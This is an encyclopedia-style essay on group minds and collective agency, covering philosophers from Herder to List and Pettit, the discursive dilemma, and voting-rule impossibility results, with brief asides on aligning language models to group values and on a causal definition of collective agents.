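# Group minds and collective intelligence: do groups have their own moral logic and agency?

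## What would it mean for a group to have a mind or a moral logic of its own?

Philosophers and social scientists who study group agency and collective intelligence ask whether a group can think, act and judge in its own right, or whether talk of a group's mind is only shorthand for talk about its members. Philosophers of history considered this question in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and psychologists disagreed about it in the 1920s. Researchers have since returned to it in work on courts, committees, crowds and national cultures.

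A group's moral logic is a way of judging right and wrong that belongs to the group. The phrase has a different sense for each of three readings of a sentence such as "the nation believes the death penalty is wrong". The sentence could mean that an organised body acting for the nation, such as a parliament or a supreme court, has reached this judgement through its own procedures. It could mean that people judge differently when they act together, so that citizens in an assembly or a jury room condemn what many of them would have excused at home. Or it could mean that most people in the population hold this view.

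The three claims are independent. A supreme court can strike down a law that most citizens favour, with judges who would each have reached the same verdict alone. A crowd can sway its members' judgement and then disperse, leaving no decision-making body or lasting common view. A population can agree almost unanimously and still be unable to act on that agreement. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs gives the example of five friends who each wish that they would all go out to a bar. None knows that the others wish it too, so all five stay at home. Roelofs argues that they lack open knowledge of one another's wishes. Other collections of like-minded people fail to act because they cannot settle on a common plan, or because each person would rather leave the effort to someone else.

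Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that a group is an organised agent requires looking at how it forms decisions and whether it acts on them. Showing that people judge differently in a group requires comparing what they decide alone with what they decide together. Showing that a population shares an outlook requires asking its members, since a working constitution is no evidence that they agree. But a survey in which 80 per cent of a country condemns bribery is no evidence that the country is an agent.

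### Summative and non-summative accounts

Philosophers usually begin with belief. On a summative account, a group believes or values something when most or all of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* traces this view to Anthony Quinton, who treated statements about a group's attitudes as shorthand for statements about its members, and it credits Margaret Gilbert with the label. The account suits many ordinary remarks. For example, we can capture the full meaning of "the people in the park believed it would rain and ran for shelter" by describing what each person believed and did.

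A non-summative account denies that a group's belief is a tally of its members' beliefs. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), Gilbert argued that such an account better fits the everyday understanding of group belief, and proposed that a group believes something when its members jointly accept it. On Roelofs's reading of Gilbert, people can jointly believe what none of them privately believes, because as members they feel bound to speak and act as though it were true. A party spokesman, for example, may defend the agreed line. Critics reply that this is acceptance rather than belief, because people adopt such a line voluntarily and for a purpose, whereas individuals mostly form beliefs without choosing them.

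The boundary between the two camps depends on how much agreement a summative account requires. The strictest version requires all members to hold the belief and the usual one requires most, but *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* describes a dispute in which summativists require only at least one. There may be no single right answer. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a response to Jennifer Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups*, defends a pluralist view on which different ascriptions need different accounts. That seems right for the newspaper sentence, which is summative by definition if it is about most of the population but need not be if it is about a court or parliament. The claim that people judge differently in company does not belong to either camp, since one could count the opinions in the room and still need the group to explain why people hold them.

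One can reject the summative account and still hold that a group's mind depends on its members, and the concept of supervenience makes this dependence precise. Facts of one kind supervene on facts of another kind when the first cannot change unless the second change, as the picture on a screen cannot change unless some pixel does. If facts about a group supervene on facts about its members, then any two situations that are the same in everything true of the members, including their attitudes, their relations and the rules they accept, are also the same in everything true of the group. The converse does not follow, because the same facts about a group can hold with many different sets of facts about its members, as when a club keeps its policy while its whole membership turns over.

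Suppose two committees of three each split two to one in favour of a proposal. The committee that uses majority rule approves it, and the one that requires unanimity does not. The simple summative account assigns both committees the same belief, because most members of each are in favour, yet their verdicts differ. Supervenience still holds, because the two committees' members accept different rules, which is a fact about the members. (Where outsiders fix the rules, as legislators do for a court, M must also include facts about the outsiders.) A group's judgement can therefore depend wholly on people without being the sum of their judgements.

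### State, nation and cultural group

The word "nation" is also ambiguous. A state is a governing organisation with offices, laws and procedures. A nation is a people whose members see themselves as a unit. A cultural group is a population with common practices and meanings, whether or not its members see themselves that way. The three often don't coincide. Belgium is one state with Dutch-speaking and French-speaking communities, and many Kurds regard themselves as a nation although they live in several states and have no state of their own.

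Whether a group is a state, a nation or a cultural group affects which claims about it are plausible. In *Groups with Minds of their Own*, the philosopher Philip Pettit classes states with museums and libraries, as organisations with a specific function to perform. He places linguistic groups among those whose common feature affects how members behave towards one another "without leading them to do anything in common". A state is therefore the easiest of the three to see as an organised agent, while nations and cultural groups are better examined for a shared outlook. Evidence about a government's decisions does not apply to the people it governs. Much of the older literature did not distinguish between states, nations and cultural groups.

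### From the spirit of a people to the group fallacy

Johann Gottfried Herder, in *Materials for the Philosophy of the History of Mankind* (1784), called a people "as much a plant of nature as is a family". He concluded that the most natural state contains one people with one national character, and that an empire that forces a hundred peoples together is a monstrosity. The encyclopedia article *Johann Gottfried Herder* quotes his remark that each nationality has its centre of happiness within itself, which comes close to giving each people its own standard of a good life. But Barnard (2003) stresses in *Herder on Nationality, Humanity, and History* that Herder also placed each distinctive culture within a wider humanity and knew the dangers of ethnic fanaticism.

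Hegel's philosophy is in large part a systematic development of Herder's ideas about mind and history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottfried von Herder*. Hegel gave the state a far larger role than Herder had. In his lectures on the philosophy of history, he called the state "the moral Whole" and said that a people's constitution forms one spirit with its religion, art and philosophy. On this view, morality lies first in laws and customs (*Sittlichkeit*, or ethical life) and only later in private conviction. An Athenian citizen, for example, did what the city required almost from instinct. Hegel rejected counting individual opinions to find the people's will, because any faction can present itself as the People. This is a very strong non-summative account, and it is hard to test because, if the institutions express the people's spirit, citizens who reject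 them have misunderstood themselves, and their dissent never counts as evidence against the theory.

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim wanted a version of the idea that science could study. His term "collective representations" covers ways of thinking, such as religious symbols, that express how a group conceives of itself and of the things that affect it. His 1898 essay in *Sociology and Philosophy* compares the relation between society and individuals to that between mind and brain, in which the mind depends on the brain yet has some independence from it. In the preface to the second edition of *The Rules of Sociological Method*, he added that a living cell contains only chemical particles, none of them alive, and that bronze is hard although copper, tin and lead are soft. He inferred that the mentality of groups "has its own laws", while granting that society contains nothing except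 individuals and denying that collective consciousness is a substance. The analogies establish that a combination can have properties its elements lack, but not that thinking is one of them in the case of society. Durkheim's remarks on institutions are more persuasive, because earlier generations made most institutions and so nobody now living can discover their causes by introspection.

In *The Crowd* (1895), Gustave Le Bon argued that people who gather under certain conditions temporarily acquire a "collective mind" that makes them feel, think and act quite differently from how each would alone. He named three causes: a sense of power that comes with anonymity, the contagion of feeling from one person to the next, and a suggestibility like that of hypnosis. On his account, a crowd's morality could be worse or better than that of its members. His examples were the peaceable citizens of the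 French revolutionary Convention, who sent innocent people to the guillotine, and the nobles who gave up their privileges on the night of 4 August 1789, which he thought none of them would have done alone. This is weak evidence, since nobody had asked the same nobles in private. Le Bon also relied throughout on notions of inherited racial character that later science has abandoned. Still, experiments can test whether being in a group changes moral judgement, for better or worse.

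In *The Group Mind* (1920), the British psychologist William McDougall gave the period's most careful defence of the phrase "group mind". He provisionally rejected any collective consciousness over and above that of individuals, and he repudiated Hegel's political philosophy in the preface. He defined a mind as "an organised system of mental or purposive forces" and held that a highly organised society satisfies the definition. Such a system exists "over and above, though not independently of," its members, which is very nearly a statement of supervenience. McDougall argued that the German population after the First World War could become a different nation by changing its organisation, although the individuals would be mostly the same.

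The sociologist Robert MacIver had already objected to an earlier statement of this view. He said that a collection of trees is not a collective tree, and that if England has a collective mind, it is unclear why Birmingham and each of its wards should not have one too. McDougall answered that group mentality comes in degrees, and that even a forest has a rudimentary collective life because it remains the same forest after every tree has been replaced, and it shelters and waters the trees within it. A whole can therefore persist and shape its parts, but forests do both without having minds, so McDougall's case depends on the definition, and on whether organised purpose is enough for a mind.

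The American psychologist Floyd Allport rejected the idea that groups have minds. In *Social Psychology* (1924), he argued that the psychology of groups belongs "essentially and entirely" to the psychology of individuals. Consciousness depends on a nervous system, which a crowd lacks. The "army personality" is a set of habits that each soldier keeps while on leave. A university's traditions exist in the attitudes of its teachers and students. If all the members of a group died at once, its supposed mind would vanish with them. Allport's *The Group Fallacy in Relation to Social Science*, published the same year, defined the group fallacy as the error of explaining events by the group as a whole rather than by the individuals in it. Saying that a mob is violent because mobs are emotional and irrational only redescribes the violence, and cannot explain why one crowd loots grocery stores and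 another lynches Black people.

Allport's complaint about circular explanation is sound, and it is a strong objection to Le Bon. His point about nervous systems proves less. It rules out a collective consciousness, but McDougall had already given that up, and Allport's own psychology denied that consciousness causes behaviour, so the absence of a collective consciousness cannot by itself show that groups do not act. Allport also accepted that company changes people, and held that individuals in a crowd excite one another to a pitch that none would reach alone. The remaining disagreement is about explanation. Supervenience does not settle it, because even if group facts depend on members, the best explanation of an event might mention either the members one by one or the way they are organised. Two replies from 1924 addressed this issue. *Review of F. H. Allport's "The Group Fallacy and Social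 Science"* objected that no sociologist of the day believed in a social psyche except in a functional sense, in which society acts *as if* it had one. Emory Bogardus, in *Discussion of F. H. Allport's "The Group Fallacy and Social Science"*, warned of an opposite "individual" fallacy, since a person is as much a product of group relationships as an independent unit.

Later theorists of group agency kept McDougall's emphasis on organisation and the functional reading of mental terms, but dropped the spirit of the people and mostly dropped the collective consciousness. Pettit, for example, argues that certain organised groups have minds of their own but denies that any higher *Geist* (spirit) absorbs the minds of individuals. This notion of mind is deliberately minimal. On Roelofs's account, roughly, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to intend whatever one believes will bring it about,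 and to believe something is to be disposed to form the intentions that would serve one's desires if it were true. Neither definition mentions neurons or feelings, so a committee could in principle meet both. Any further requirements for agency concern how it is organised. The typical example is now a court or company board rather than a nation. Le Bon's claim about crowds passed to experimental psychologists, who could test it without assuming hypnosis. Herder's claim about national character became partly a matter for surveys, which must measure how far the members of a nation or culture agree.

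### Whose values an AI system follows

These distinctions now have a practical use in the design of language models. A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word or fragment of a word is in a text, and writes by adding one fragment after another. Developers fit it to a very large body of text and then train it further, often using people's ratings of its answers or written principles. Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with chosen human values, and because people disagree about values, someone has to choose which ones. When people in many countries ask a model about abortion, insults to religion or what adult children owe their parents, both answering and declining to answer suit some people's values better than others'. The unit of alignment is the person, group or population whose values the developers take as the target.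 If they pick a nation, they still have to decide whether the model should follow the state's laws and declared policy, the conclusions citizens reach when they deliberate together, or the answers most residents give to a survey. These can differ on a question such as the death penalty.

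## When does a group count as an agent?

A group agent is a group organised so that it has its own goals and beliefs and acts on them. The best-known account is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They illustrate agency with a simple robot that scans the bottles, cups and glasses on a table and sets upright any that have fallen over. The robot has no feelings or language, but it registers where things are, has a goal, and moves in ways that achieve it. List and Pettit argue that some groups of people are agents in the same sense.

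In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has representational states, which serve as its beliefs about how things are. It also has motivational states, which serve as its desires or goals about how it would like things to be. Finally, it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

An airline meets all three conditions. Its representational states are the forecasts, accounts and risk assessments that its board has adopted to base decisions on. A forecast that sits unread on one analyst's computer does not count, because nothing the airline does depends on it. Its motivational states are targets, such as opening routes to Asia, that the board has written into its strategy and budget. Its capacity to act lies in the offices with authority to lease aircraft, hire crews and sign contracts. If the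 forecast price of fuel rises, the airline buys fuel in advance or drops its least profitable routes. List allows for deep disagreement among members, such as directors quarrelling over strategy, provided that we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall.

The pedestrians on a street at noon meet none of the conditions as a group. Each has beliefs about the traffic, but no record or procedure combines these into a single view that guides the crowd. Nor does the crowd as a whole have a destination, though each person in it does. The crowd can still have effects and even a pattern, since people walking in opposite directions often sort themselves into lanes. But the lanes form because each person tries to avoid collisions. If a barrier closed half the pavement, the crowd would have no goal of its own to pursue by another route.

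### The intentional stance

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so we need a test for whether a group has any. List uses one that the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed. We predict what a volcano or the solar system will do from physical laws and causes, which Dennett calls the physical stance. We predict what a person will do by assuming that she has certain beliefs and goals and will act in ways that would achieve the goals if the beliefs were true. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional agent.

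Suppose a government puts a tariff on imported steel. If we know that a carmaker seeks profit and has learned of the tariff, we can predict that it will look for domestic suppliers, lobby for an exemption or raise its prices, without knowing anything about its individual employees. Ascribing a goal to a crowd of pedestrians predicts nothing that their separate errands don't already predict. But Dennett doesn't specify how useful or voluminous the predictions must be, so even a thermostat passes his test to a small degree if we credit it with wanting the room at 20 degrees.

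### The indispensability argument

Passing a test for prediction might seem to show only that talk of a company's aims is a handy metaphor. List argues that it is more than that:

1. To make sense of how certain organised groups behave, we have to treat them as agents.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has the property.
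3. So we have a provisional justification for believing that these groups really are agents.

List supports the first premise with examples from the social sciences. Economists apply models of rational choice to firms, and a profit-maximising firm may fit the model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a strategic game.

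Both examples have rival explanations. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that a firm is a web of contracts among people with conflicting aims, and warned against treating it as a person with motives. The political scientist Graham Allison, in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, compared a model of each government as a single rational actor with models of organisational routine and of bargaining among officials. For example, the Soviet failure to camouflage the missile sites is hard to explain as one planner's choice, but easier to explain if the crews built the sites as they always had at home. Roth (2014) argues more generally, in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, that an argument from social science is weaker than one from a branch of physics with no serious competitor. He adds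 that some groups need no group-level explanation at all. A group under a charismatic leader may be like a puppet, which we do not credit with a mind when we can see the puppeteer.

The second premise applies a general policy of accepting that something exists if the best theories of the subject require it. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, so we have reason to think both are real. This justification is provisional because theories change. Usefulness alone would not be enough to justify believing that something exists. Navigators can still find their position by imagining the stars on a sphere that turns around the Earth, but nobody infers that the sphere exists, because astronomers have a better theory that also explains why the method works.

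Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, thinks that group agents are like that sphere. On her view, "group agent" is shorthand for a number of individuals who have synchronised their intentions, and only the individuals exist. One could in principle trace everything that happens within and between groups to individuals, although the account might be very long. She compares the laws of thermodynamics, which describe a gas briefly but reduce to the statistical mechanics of its particles. This comparison does not establish that only the individuals exist. Physicists who reduce the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules have explained temperature, and they do not conclude that gases have none. Similarly, a company might still be an agent even if someone could reduce its decisions to its employees' actions.

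Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "have to" means in its premises. If it means that no other explanation is possible even in principle, the first premise is probably false, because facts about a group are fixed by facts about people, and a complete enough description of the people would explain every decision. If it means only that the alternative is too laborious, the first premise is true of many firms, but then the conclusion depends on our limits and not on anything about the firms.

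A third reading is more promising. Suppose that the carmaker would have turned to domestic steel whoever had sat on its board. A full record of the actual directors' discussions and votes would show how the decision came about, but not that other directors would have made the same one. Describing the carmaker as an agent captures this fact about it. An individualist can answer that the fact follows from the rules and incentives facing anyone on the board. But those rules and incentives are a large part of what List and Pettit mean by the organisation of a group agent, so the two sides disagree about little more than whether to use the word "agent".

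List and Pettit also make the stronger claim that facts about group agents do not readily reduce to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that their main argument for this is invalid. One could accept that criticism and still believe in group agents, just as one can believe in temperature while accepting that it reduces to the motion of molecules. Roth finds it awkward that List and Pettit rely on Dennett to defend the reality of group minds, because Roth reads Dennett as an instrumentalist, who treats the intentional stance as a tool for prediction without any commitment about what exists.

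Roth suggests that Pettit's own writings support another version of the argument, which starts from the members rather than the social scientist. The members of a court or a political party have to decide what to do together, and they cannot pursue their purposes well if the group's decisions contradict one another. They therefore need to hold the group to consistent judgements, whether or not the theory of the firm is correct. But people can deceive themselves about what they are doing together, and Pettit would need to explain why it is rational for each of them to take part. The argument also shows at most that members must reason as if the group had one mind, not that it has one.

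### Robustness across circumstances and members

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, treats it as central to agency that an agent pursues its goals across significantly different situations and adjusts what it does to each. The carmaker that would have acted the same way under other directors has this feature. A sunflower turns reliably towards the sun, but Pettit denies that it is an agent because it copes with only one narrow kind of change.

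Pettit's main example is a group that fails this requirement. People on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, none can do it alone, and all of them can see that a human chain would work, so they form one and pull the child out. They have acted together, with a common goal and plan, but Pettit says they lack a plan for making plans. Suppose there had been a life raft on the beach, or the same people had been hiking and had seen the child on a crumbling cliff edge. Nothing about the group settles what it would have done, so we could only guess what plan, if any, such helpful individuals would have come up with.

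A company, church or club has procedures that determine, at least roughly, how it would revise its beliefs and intentions if circumstances changed, and they continue to do so when members change their minds or leave. When the governor of a central bank retires, for example, the bank still raises interest rates if inflation runs above its target. These procedures work only in the situations that the group is organised to handle, so group agency comes in degrees. If people on a beach founded a lifeguard club with a rota and an emergency manual, they would become a group agent with a narrow range. A jury is harder to classify, because it has procedures for weighing whatever evidence the lawyers bring but no purpose beyond a single trial.

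Pettit's other four elements explain how independent people could achieve this. Members must go along with what the group requires of them and do so knowingly, unlike bees in a hive. They need not do so willingly, since some people take a job to avoid starving. They must also accept some voice as settling what the group thinks and wants. Thomas Hobbes, from whom Pettit takes the idea, allowed this voice to be one person's. Pettit concedes that such a group may really be one individual with many helpers. He holds that members normally have to construct a voice by voting and then correcting the results when they conflict. Because this voice constitutes the group's mind rather than reporting on it, a company that announces an intention cannot later claim that it misread its own intentions. It can therefore make commitments that others can rely on.

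### Acting together without forming an agent

The rescuers on the beach show that acting together may help to make people a group agent but is not enough to do so. List holds that when workers go on strike, the individuals remain the agents, even if they share intentions and bring about a result that none could achieve alone. Three philosophers have given rival accounts of what joins people who act together, and a strike is a good case for comparing them.

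Michael Bratman explains joint action through the plans of individuals. Two people paint a house together when each intends that they paint it, and that they do so partly because the other intends it too. Their detailed plans must also fit together, and all of this must be out in the open between them. If one is set on red paint and the other on blue, their plans do not fit together. If one forces the other to take part at gunpoint, the painting does not come about through the other's intention in the right way. Strikers satisfy the account when each intends that they all stop work, relies on the others' intending it too, and settles on the same morning and the same gates. Every intention here belongs to a worker, and Bratman does not have to posit a further agent. Roth notes, however, that Bratman describes a shared intention as a state of a system of several people, which organises their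 joint planning much as an ordinary intention organises one person's conduct over time. Bratman's individuals therefore already have something in common with a group agent.

Margaret Gilbert thinks that this leaves out what the participants owe one another. If two people are out for a walk together and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness to do something as a body, and which none of them can cancel alone. On this view, a worker who votes for the strike and then goes back to work has failed the others, even if she had good reasons and made no separate promise to anyone. Bratman can reply that the obligations come from the assurances that people who act together usually give one another. Gilbert calls jointly committed people a plural subject, a "we" that is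 more than a set of personal plans. But a plural subject can last for a single walk and need not be able to form further goals, so it can fall well short of the agent that List and Pettit describe.

Raimo Tuomela locates the difference in how each person reasons. A worker who strikes in what he calls the I-mode does so because she wants higher pay and expects the strike to bring it. In the we-mode, she strikes because the workforce has accepted striking as its course, and she asks what "we" should do before asking what she should do. Spiegel reports that the psychologist Michael Tomasello applies this distinction to chimpanzees, which hunt monkeys in coordinated parties although each animal tries to keep the catch for itself. Tomasello classes this as group behaviour in the I-mode. Tuomela comes closest of the three to List and Pettit. In his later work he accepted that we-mode groups can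 be agents in a functional sense, but held that their attitudes exist only because members attribute them to the group. We-mode reasoning in a single strike would still not give the workforce the procedures that Pettit requires.

The workers' trade union does have those procedures. It has a rule book, an elected executive and a strike fund, and it can respond to a new offer by calling off the strike, continuing it or going to court. It will also negotiate next year's pay, perhaps under a different executive. The union's members and the strikers may be the same people, but only the union is a group agent.

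### A causal definition

In May 2026 Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turned the intentional stance into a mathematical test. Their concern is that several simple AI systems might unintentionally form a collective agent with goals that none of them has, but the definition applies to any group. It compares two causal models. The detailed model contains each member as a separate decision-maker. The simple model replaces the members with one decision-maker, the group. A causal model specifies what would happen under an intervention, meaning a change that someone makes from outside, such as a tax that alters what members prefer. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention *y* in a chosen range,

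P(τ(V); y) = P*(V*; ω(y)).

Here V is the outcomes in the detailed model, V* is the outcomes in the simple one, and P and P* are their probabilities. τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and ω does the same for interventions. In words, changing something among the members and then summarising the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the group. If a model has several equilibria, the two models' sets of equilibria must match.

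The group is a collective agent if its choices in a simple model that passes this test are rational given some goal. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take "rational" to mean that the group makes the best response to whatever everything else does. Anything, even a stone, responds rationally to a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well, so they distinguish trivial agents from non-trivial ones, which must change their policy in at least some circumstances.

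They tested the idea on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country will pollute. Each citizen's welfare is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. The interventions lowered *a*, the citizens' appetite for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers then modelled each country as one agent with a welfare function of the same form. They trained a neural network to predict how changes among citizens alter the country's preferences, and measured the error in the predicted pollution. Their baseline was a forecast that ignored the interventions.

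The 1,000 citizens were the same throughout, so the differences in the results came from the voting rule. Under a rule that picks the level with the greatest total welfare, and uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile, treating countries as agents cut the error by 95.0 per cent. This success was guaranteed in theory, because the sum of the citizens' welfare functions has the same form as the country's. Median voting had no such guarantee, so its 88.6 per cent reduction in error is more informative. When a randomly chosen citizen dictated each country's policy, the model did 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline. Part of that failure comes from predicting a single figure when the outcome depends on a lottery. But it also makes sense in Pettit's terms, since a country whose goals change with every draw has no stable goals. The simulation is a proof of concept and doesn't establish whether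 real nations meet the conditions.

Two smaller examples show that having a common goal is different from being a collective agent. In one, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. Their interests are identical, yet they can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would never settle on 0, so Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the pair is not a collective agent. The friends who all want to go out but all stay at home are in a similar position. Players who reasoned in Tuomela's we-mode would ask what "we" should choose, and pick 1. The other example is a common machine-learning design in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's goal is accuracy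 and the actor's is a high predicted score. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they pass the test for being a single agent with that aim.

This adds to Dennett's test. Predictions have to remain correct when someone changes the members' situation, as well as in the normal run of events, which makes part of Pettit's demand for robustness precise. The framework could also treat changes of membership as interventions that replace one person's preferences with another's, although the simulation kept its citizens fixed. The size of the error measures how far a group falls short of being an agent. But the verdict depends on the modeller's choices, including the range of interventions and the standard of rationality. The two players with identical interests would count as a collective agent if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt.

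The definition is also purely behavioural, and Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that it covers everything philosophers mean by agency. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, approaches group minds through the philosophy of cognitive science and asks what makes a state or process cognitive, which a match between two models of behaviour does not settle. Whether a market counts as an agent can depend on the definition used. Jørgensen and colleagues mention buyers and sellers, who have opposed objectives, among the groups that we might intuitively regard as a collective agent, and in simple economic models a competitive market does behave like a single planner who maximises the total gains from trade. List and Pettit count firms as agents, but not markets. Traders do not recognise any authority that states the market's goals, and they can take part without knowing that it has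 a goal.

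## Can a group's judgements depart from those of its members?

A hospital's ethics committee has three members, Ana, Ben and Cara, who must decide whether a medical trial is permissible. All three accept that it is permissible if and only if the risk to patients is small and their consent is valid. They vote as follows.

| | Is the risk small? | Is the consent valid? | Is the trial permissible? |
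|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent. Ben thinks the patients did not understand what they signed, Cara thinks the drug is dangerous, and either worry is a good reason to say no. But the majority's answers break the rule that everyone accepts, because a different pair forms the majority on each condition. Ana and Ben think the risk is small, Ana and Cara think the consent is valid, and only Ana thinks both.

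The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges can vote directly on liability, or vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results. The two methods can give opposite verdicts, which is known as the doctrinal paradox. Pettit generalised it into the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions give inconsistent answers although every voter is consistent. The votes can be months apart. A political party might vote in March against raising taxes and in June for more spending on defence, then find in September that most members also want more spending in every other area.

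### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that a better voting rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that a very wide class of rules cannot. They assume that each member's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete means that for every proposition under discussion, the member accepts either it or its negation. Consistent means that she never accepts both. Deductively closed means that she accepts any proposition under discussion that follows from others she accepts. The theorem states that no procedure can guarantee a set of group judgements with these same three properties while also meeting three conditions:

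- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements that members might hold.
- Anonymity: swapping the members' judgements among them makes no difference to the result, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

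The committee's votes alone show why. Let P be "the risk is small" and Q be "the consent is valid". The trial is permissible if and only if "P and Q" is true.

1. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither.
2. P has two supporters (Ana and Ben), Q has two (Ana and Cara), and "not both P and Q" has two (Ben and Cara). The committee must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them.
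3. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts "not both P and Q".
4. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has not accepted the negation. But P follows from "P and Q", so the committee must also accept P, which it has not done.

Universal domain prevents the committee from ruling out this combination of votes. The argument does not assume majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two thirds, or even one that favours minorities. It extends to any larger odd number of members by adding pairs of members, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything. In a group with an even number of members, "P and Q" and its negation can have equal support, and the group must then accept both or neither.

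The theorem shows what a procedure can guarantee, not how often voting fails. If Cara had shared all of Ben's opinions, majority voting would have worked. Systematicity is the easiest condition to dispute, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. A committee has reason to treat permissibility differently from risk and consent, because permissibility depends on them. Later theorems reach similar results with weaker conditions.

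### Ways out of the dilemma

A group that wants consistent judgements has to give something up. It can give up universal domain if its members can sit in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's judgements are consistent because hers are. Ana, Ben and Cara cannot be seated this way. Discussion might bring people's opinions into this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

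A group can also give up anonymity and let its chair decide, but then its judgements are just the chair's. Or it can give up completeness by requiring more than a bare majority. With three connected questions, requiring more than two thirds of the votes prevents contradictions. In a committee of three this means unanimity, and our committee would reach no judgement on any question.

The remaining approach is to give up systematicity and let the answers to some questions settle others. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee votes on risk and consent and uses the results to decide whether the trial is permissible, so it approves the trial. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on permissibility and rejects the trial. But Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019) that the conclusion-based procedure may leave a group without definite beliefs to support its decision.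 If the researchers ask what they should change, the committee has no answer, because most of its members think the risk is small and most think the consent is valid.

More generally, the committee can take the questions in sequence and let earlier answers settle any later question they logically determine. The result then depends on the order in which the committee takes the questions.

| Order of questions | Is the risk small? | Is the consent valid? | Is the trial permissible? |
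|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, consent, permissibility | Yes | Yes | Yes (derived) |
| Permissibility, risk, consent | Yes | No (derived) | No |
| Permissibility, consent, risk | No (derived) | Yes | No |

These three results are the opinions of Ana, Ben and Cara respectively, so the order of the votes determines whose opinion prevails. When the votes are months apart, that order may depend simply on when each question comes up.

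A fixed sequence can also lock in a mistake. Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013) quotes Pettit's later view that a person who sees what her beliefs imply may reasonably give up one of them instead of accepting the implication. List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* therefore describes a procedure in which the early votes are non-binding straw votes. If the results are inconsistent, the members consider every way of restoring consistency and vote on which to adopt.

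This is closer to how a careful person thinks, but it does not guarantee a result either. Our committee could repair its judgements by approving the trial, by deciding that the consent is invalid or by deciding that the risk is not small. If members vote for their own opinions, each repair gets one vote. *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan, 2017) notes that comparing three or more repairs two at a time may not help, because majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, suppose Ana ranks Ben's repair second, Ben ranks Cara's second, and Cara ranks Ana's second. Then two of the three members prefer Ana's repair to Ben's, two prefer Ben's to Cara's, and two prefer Cara's to Ana's.

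### Pettit's inference to a group mind

Premise-based voting commits the committee to approving a trial that two of its three members think impermissible. A group can even decide to do something that all its members oppose. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the protection would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has two votes out of three, so under the premise-based procedure the chair can announce that the group will give up the pay rise. At that moment, no member thinks the group should give it up or intends that it will. The members form that intention afterwards, as a result of the group's decision.

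A summative account has no room for this judgement, since not one member holds it. Pettit makes it part of a longer argument that some groups have minds of their own:

1. A group that pursues a common purpose over time has to make judgements about how to pursue it, and so builds up a record.
2. Sooner or later, its past judgements will imply an answer to a new question, and most members may favour a different answer.
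3. A group that lets such contradictions stand cannot pursue its purpose effectively or get others to take it seriously. Nor can it remove them by always abandoning its earlier commitments.
4. The group must therefore reason as a group and keep its judgements consistent, even if this sometimes means overruling most of its members.
5. Anything that keeps its beliefs and intentions consistent in this way, and acts on them, functions as a mind. Because the group's judgements can differ from those of its members, this mind is distinct from theirs.

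Pettit insists that none of this is mysterious, because the group's judgements still supervene on facts about its members, including their readiness to accept the procedure. He also contrasts a party with an electorate. An opinion poll may find majorities for lower taxes, more spending on defence and more on everything else, but nobody can fairly accuse the electorate of contradicting itself because, unlike a party, it has not undertaken to make its opinions fit together.

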